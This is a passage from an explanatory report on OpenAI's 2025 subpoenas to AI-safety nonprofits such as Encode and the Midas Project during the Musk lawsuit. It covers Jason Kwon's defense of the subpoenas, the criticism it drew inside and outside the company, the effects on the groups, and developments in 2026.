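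Kwon said OpenAI had checked with its outside law firm, which had used its standard vendor to deliver the papers. He said deputies commonly work part-time as process servers, who deliver legal documents. He added that "they called Calvin ahead of time" to arrange the delivery, so "it should not have been a surprise".

It is ordinary to serve a subpoena at someone's home. Under Rule 45, any adult who is not a party to the case, including a deputy earning extra money, can serve a subpoena by handing it to the person named in it. It is less clear whether Calvin had any warning. Kwon was passing on what others had told OpenAI, and he did not say when the call took place or whether Calvin answered it, so both accounts could be true if Calvin missed the call.

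Kwon's post also received a community note, which X users write and rate to add context. thezvi mentions the note but does not quote it, so it cannot help settle what happened.

Calvin's complaint about the second subpoena was stronger than his complaint about the man who delivered it. OpenAI had already subpoenaed Encode, and Kwon did not explain why it also needed to subpoena Calvin.

### How the dispute ended

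Encode handed over nothing. According to Kwon, Calvin's lawyers denied having some of the documents and refused to respond to other requests. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused because Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since". Kwon called the exchanges between the lawyers "civil and professional", and that may well be accurate for the period before OpenAI stopped writing.

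OpenAI could have asked a judge to order Encode to comply, but neither Kwon nor Calvin mentioned any such request. Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but wrote that "discovery is now closed, and that's that". The company may have decided that the answers were not worth a court fight, or that it would lose one. No court ruled on whether OpenAI's requests to Encode were proper.

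On the day of Kwon's post, the court was still letting Musk subpoena OpenAI's former interim chief executive, according to *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025), so discovery had not closed for everyone. That subpoena was for testimony, though, and the deadline for requesting documents may already have passed.

Calvin also wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised OpenAI more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. He was probably referring to the order at the end of August that postponed discovery into Musk's bid. Field reported that the court had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it, but was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery" that the company was trying to "drive through this opening".

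Mowshowitz read more into the judge's words, telling Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far it went in looking for links between Encode and its competitors. Calvin's "more broadly" was more accurate, since *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) mentions Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg in its summary of the order but no nonprofit. Of the nine requests to Encode, the order bears most directly on request 9, about bids for OpenAI, and on any discussion of Musk's bid covered by requests 2 and 3. It was not a ruling on the demands about Encode's donors or its work on SB 53.

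## The other nonprofits and the backlash

Encode was one of at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. Some of the others had filed nothing in Musk's lawsuit, so in his second thread Kwon gave the broader reason that these groups had campaigned against the restructuring. Nobody has shown that Musk paid for or directed any of those campaigns.

### Kwon's answer to the Midas Project

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. After Kwon defended the Encode subpoenas, Johnston asked him on X why OpenAI had also subpoenaed the Midas Project, which had no part in the Musk case.

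Kwon replied in a thread, reproduced by thezvi, that after Musk sued, several organizations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns "backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure". He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He also posted the subpoena to Johnston and pointed out that it did not mention SB 53.

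According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston answered that the group had formed 19 months earlier, which would be about March 2024. He announced it on 13 June 2024 in *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024), two months before Musk filed the federal lawsuit. But Musk had first sued OpenAI in state court at the end of February 2024, so Kwon had the order of events right if he meant that suit.

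The timing is still weak evidence of a link to Musk. In its first major campaign, the group asked Cognition, a startup that makes autonomous coding agents, to publish a safety policy. A front for Musk probably would not have started with Cognition. Within months, though, the group helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its safety and nonprofit mission.

The Midas Project also had a small budget. In 2024 it told donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund that it had started work with less than $25,000 and that its biggest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Johnston told Field that the group's tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the year before the subpoena, so if Musk was paying for it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The return limits how much Musk could have given in 2024 but doesn't cover 2025. The group also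 says on its donation page that it takes no money from the leaders of companies it monitors, which would rule out Musk as head of xAI.

Kwon had a better case on transparency. When the group launched, its website listed no staff or funders, and Johnston told a reader who asked that he wanted to protect contributors' privacy. OpenAI could have found a backer with a stake in one of its main competitors, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. But the group had disclosed the fund's small grant itself, and the grant had nothing to do with Musk.

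### Groups that filed no brief

Michael Page, the former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, named three subpoenaed groups that had filed no amicus brief in the case. They were the Midas Project, the campaign group Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). All three had criticized the restructuring, and so had the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable foundation that also received a subpoena. Page and Field described the requests as follows:

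| Group | What it had campaigned for | Requests that went beyond Musk |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page critical history, and organized an open letter asking for transparency | All its funders; OpenAI's governance; investment in OpenAI by for-profit companies |
| LASST | Joined the Not For Private Gain letter against the restructuring | All its funders; OpenAI's governance; two California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501 |
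| Ekō | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | All its funders; OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | Everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance |

Kwon was right that Johnston's subpoena left out SB 53, but Encode's covered that bill. LASST's covered AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion, and the vetoed SB 1047.

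Kwon also treated agreement with Musk as support for him by using the phrase "backing his opposition", though the restructuring had many other opponents. Page wrote that every group on his list had publicly criticized Musk. Johnston said his own group had written that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that foundation staff had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and said the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI could reasonably want to verify this, but it needed only documents about Musk to do so.

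Of the seven, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had the clearest link to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. The gift was public and ten years old, so it does not show that he was paying for criticism of OpenAI in 2025, but it gave the company a better reason to question the institute than it had to question the others.

### How many subpoenas OpenAI sent

Field counted at least seven nonprofits that had revealed subpoenas by 20 October 2025, including the five already named here, Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The true number may be higher, since the count leaves out any group that did not disclose a subpoena. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least three people individually: Calvin, Johnston and Tegmark.

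OpenAI kept sending subpoenas after the magistrate judge limited its discovery at the end of August. The Future of Life Institute received one on 2 October, eight days before Kwon wrote that discovery was closed.

Some accounts made the deliveries sound more menacing than they were. Landymore's headline describes OpenAI representatives visiting critics' houses with threats. A process server from Smoking Gun Investigations, an Oklahoma firm, knocked on Johnston's door on 19 August while he was in California. His roommate texted him, and he received the two 15-page subpoenas by email.

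### Three explanations

OpenAI may really have been looking for signs that Musk had funded the nonprofits, to support its harassment claims against him. The best evidence for this would be a specific lead OpenAI had before it sent the subpoenas, such as a payment or a witness's tip, but Kwon mentioned none. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy commentator, found the idea of Musk funding them amusing because Musk's foundation was "notoriously tightfisted".

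OpenAI's case would also be stronger if it had dropped its wider demands once a group denied having ties to Musk. It did not press Encode after the group objected, but Kwon's complaint about unanswered questions suggests that Encode's denial did not satisfy him.

The visit to Calvin's home fits Lee's suggestion that nobody had supervised the outside lawyers. Kwon had to ask the law firm how it had arranged the delivery, so he probably did not plan it. Lee's explanation would have broader support if emails showed that the firm chose the recipients and wrote the requests without OpenAI's review.

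But whoever wrote the requests knew which bills Encode and LASST had worked on, so the requests were not all copied from one template. An outside lawyer could have learned this from the groups' websites, but OpenAI's policy staff would have known it already. If Kwon already ran both the legal and policy departments in 2025, any failure to supervise the lawyers was partly his.

The argument that OpenAI meant the subpoenas to intimidate rests mainly on their timing and scope. Encode received its subpoenas while legislators were debating SB 53, and Johnston received his in what he called "the critical weeks" before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring. OpenAI also sent separate subpoenas to individuals, which added to the pressure. But the lawsuit had its own deadlines, so OpenAI's lawyers may have had to act that summer whatever their purpose.

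The choice of targets is also hard to interpret. The Tech Oversight Project had released *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, yet it had not reported a subpoena when Field's article appeared. Leaving it out would be odd whether OpenAI wanted to frighten the people behind the report or find out who had paid for it. Only internal messages about deterring critics, or about choosing subpoena recipients for their political influence, would prove intimidation, and none have become public.

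The most likely explanation is that OpenAI suspected its rivals of funding its critics, and used the lawsuit to ask about much more than that suspicion justified. Page called such a "fishing expedition" the "least bad option". He thought the subpoenas were "an effective tax on criticism" either way, because lawyers are expensive.

### Dissent inside OpenAI

Achiam, the head of mission alignment, did not accept that Musk's attacks justified the subpoenas. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but wrote that OpenAI could fight him on many public matters. He praised Calvin for speaking up and warned that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

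Achiam compared the episode with the crisis he considered OpenAI's worst, the 2024 controversy over non-disparagement agreements that had barred departing employees from criticizing the company. Kokotajlo had revealed the practice. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told Vox it was his fault that the company had taken so long to catch the problem.

The employees stood to lose their own money if they refused to sign, whereas a nonprofit could object to a subpoena and, as Encode did, hand over nothing. Achiam's comparison was about trust. He wrote that OpenAI could lose all of it if it ever even seemed "to put the little guy in our crosshairs".

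In 2024 OpenAI admitted a mistake and changed its policy, but in 2025 Kwon defended the company's actions. Mowshowitz thought Kwon's defense made the damage worse. He wrote that a prompt apology from Altman would have left him about 50% less concerned about the incident.

### Critics outside the company

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised some of the company's safety work, including its research on monitoring models' reasoning, but objected to "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas and thought employees should know. Neither claimed inside knowledge of how OpenAI had decided to send the subpoenas.

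Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, told Kwon that the requests he published did not support his account of them. He also thought Kwon showed an "extraordinary lack of empathy" in not seeing why Calvin found the experience stressful. Mowshowitz described Howard as "no friend to AI safety advocates", so his criticism did not come from loyalty to Encode's cause.

Hammond argued that OpenAI should hold itself to a higher standard because it would soon have exclusive access to "fleets" of AI agents that could do legal work. He worried that lawsuits might become a contest over who had the most computing power.

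Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Field that OpenAI's approach might suit a lawsuit between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He said the company could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

Several critics blamed Lehane because of his reputation for aggressive political campaigns. They offered no evidence that he was involved in the subpoenas, which came from the company's legal side.

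Others were milder. Ngo objected only to Lee's label "scorched-earth" and did not defend the requests. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have overreached but thanked it for "using courts like a civilized institution". He preferred that to AI companies secretly using their own systems to gather information about people. His point is fair, because the court process let Calvin object and let the public read the requests, but that is a low standard for a company.

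### Effects on the groups

The best-documented harm was to the Midas Project. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after receiving the subpoenas, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston told Field. The others may have had different reasons, and Johnston has not published their replies.

He also had to find a lawyer, who told him the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. Like Encode, he avoided handing over all the documents. Complying would have exposed confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, which he had used for *The OpenAI Files*, and private details of people who signed the open letter.

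The subpoenas do not seem to have silenced the groups. In November 2025 Tyler Whitmer of LASST discussed the restructuring for almost two hours on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, *OpenAI* (2025). Johnston was still giving interviews in early 2026, when he said the AI industry was "ready to play hardball".

Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that the episode had brought the group more attention than it had ever had. She still held back in her response, as much because Encode would have to negotiate with OpenAI for years as because of the subpoenas.

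Bell called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique" that drew attention away from OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed eight days later.

### What followed in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have apologized or announced any change in how it uses subpoenas. It did not give Field a comment before her article appeared. Kwon's October threads seem to be his last public statements on the matter.

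The subpoenas continued to affect OpenAI's standing with other charities. In 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed them among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, along with its close ties to the company and the lack of a minimum payout requirement. The article attributed the subpoenas to the foundation itself, which has some basis because OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk named the nonprofit as one of the parties bringing them.

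No regulator is known to have investigated OpenAI's treatment of its critics. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had subpoenaed the company that year. But that investigation followed a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had no reported connection with the nonprofits.
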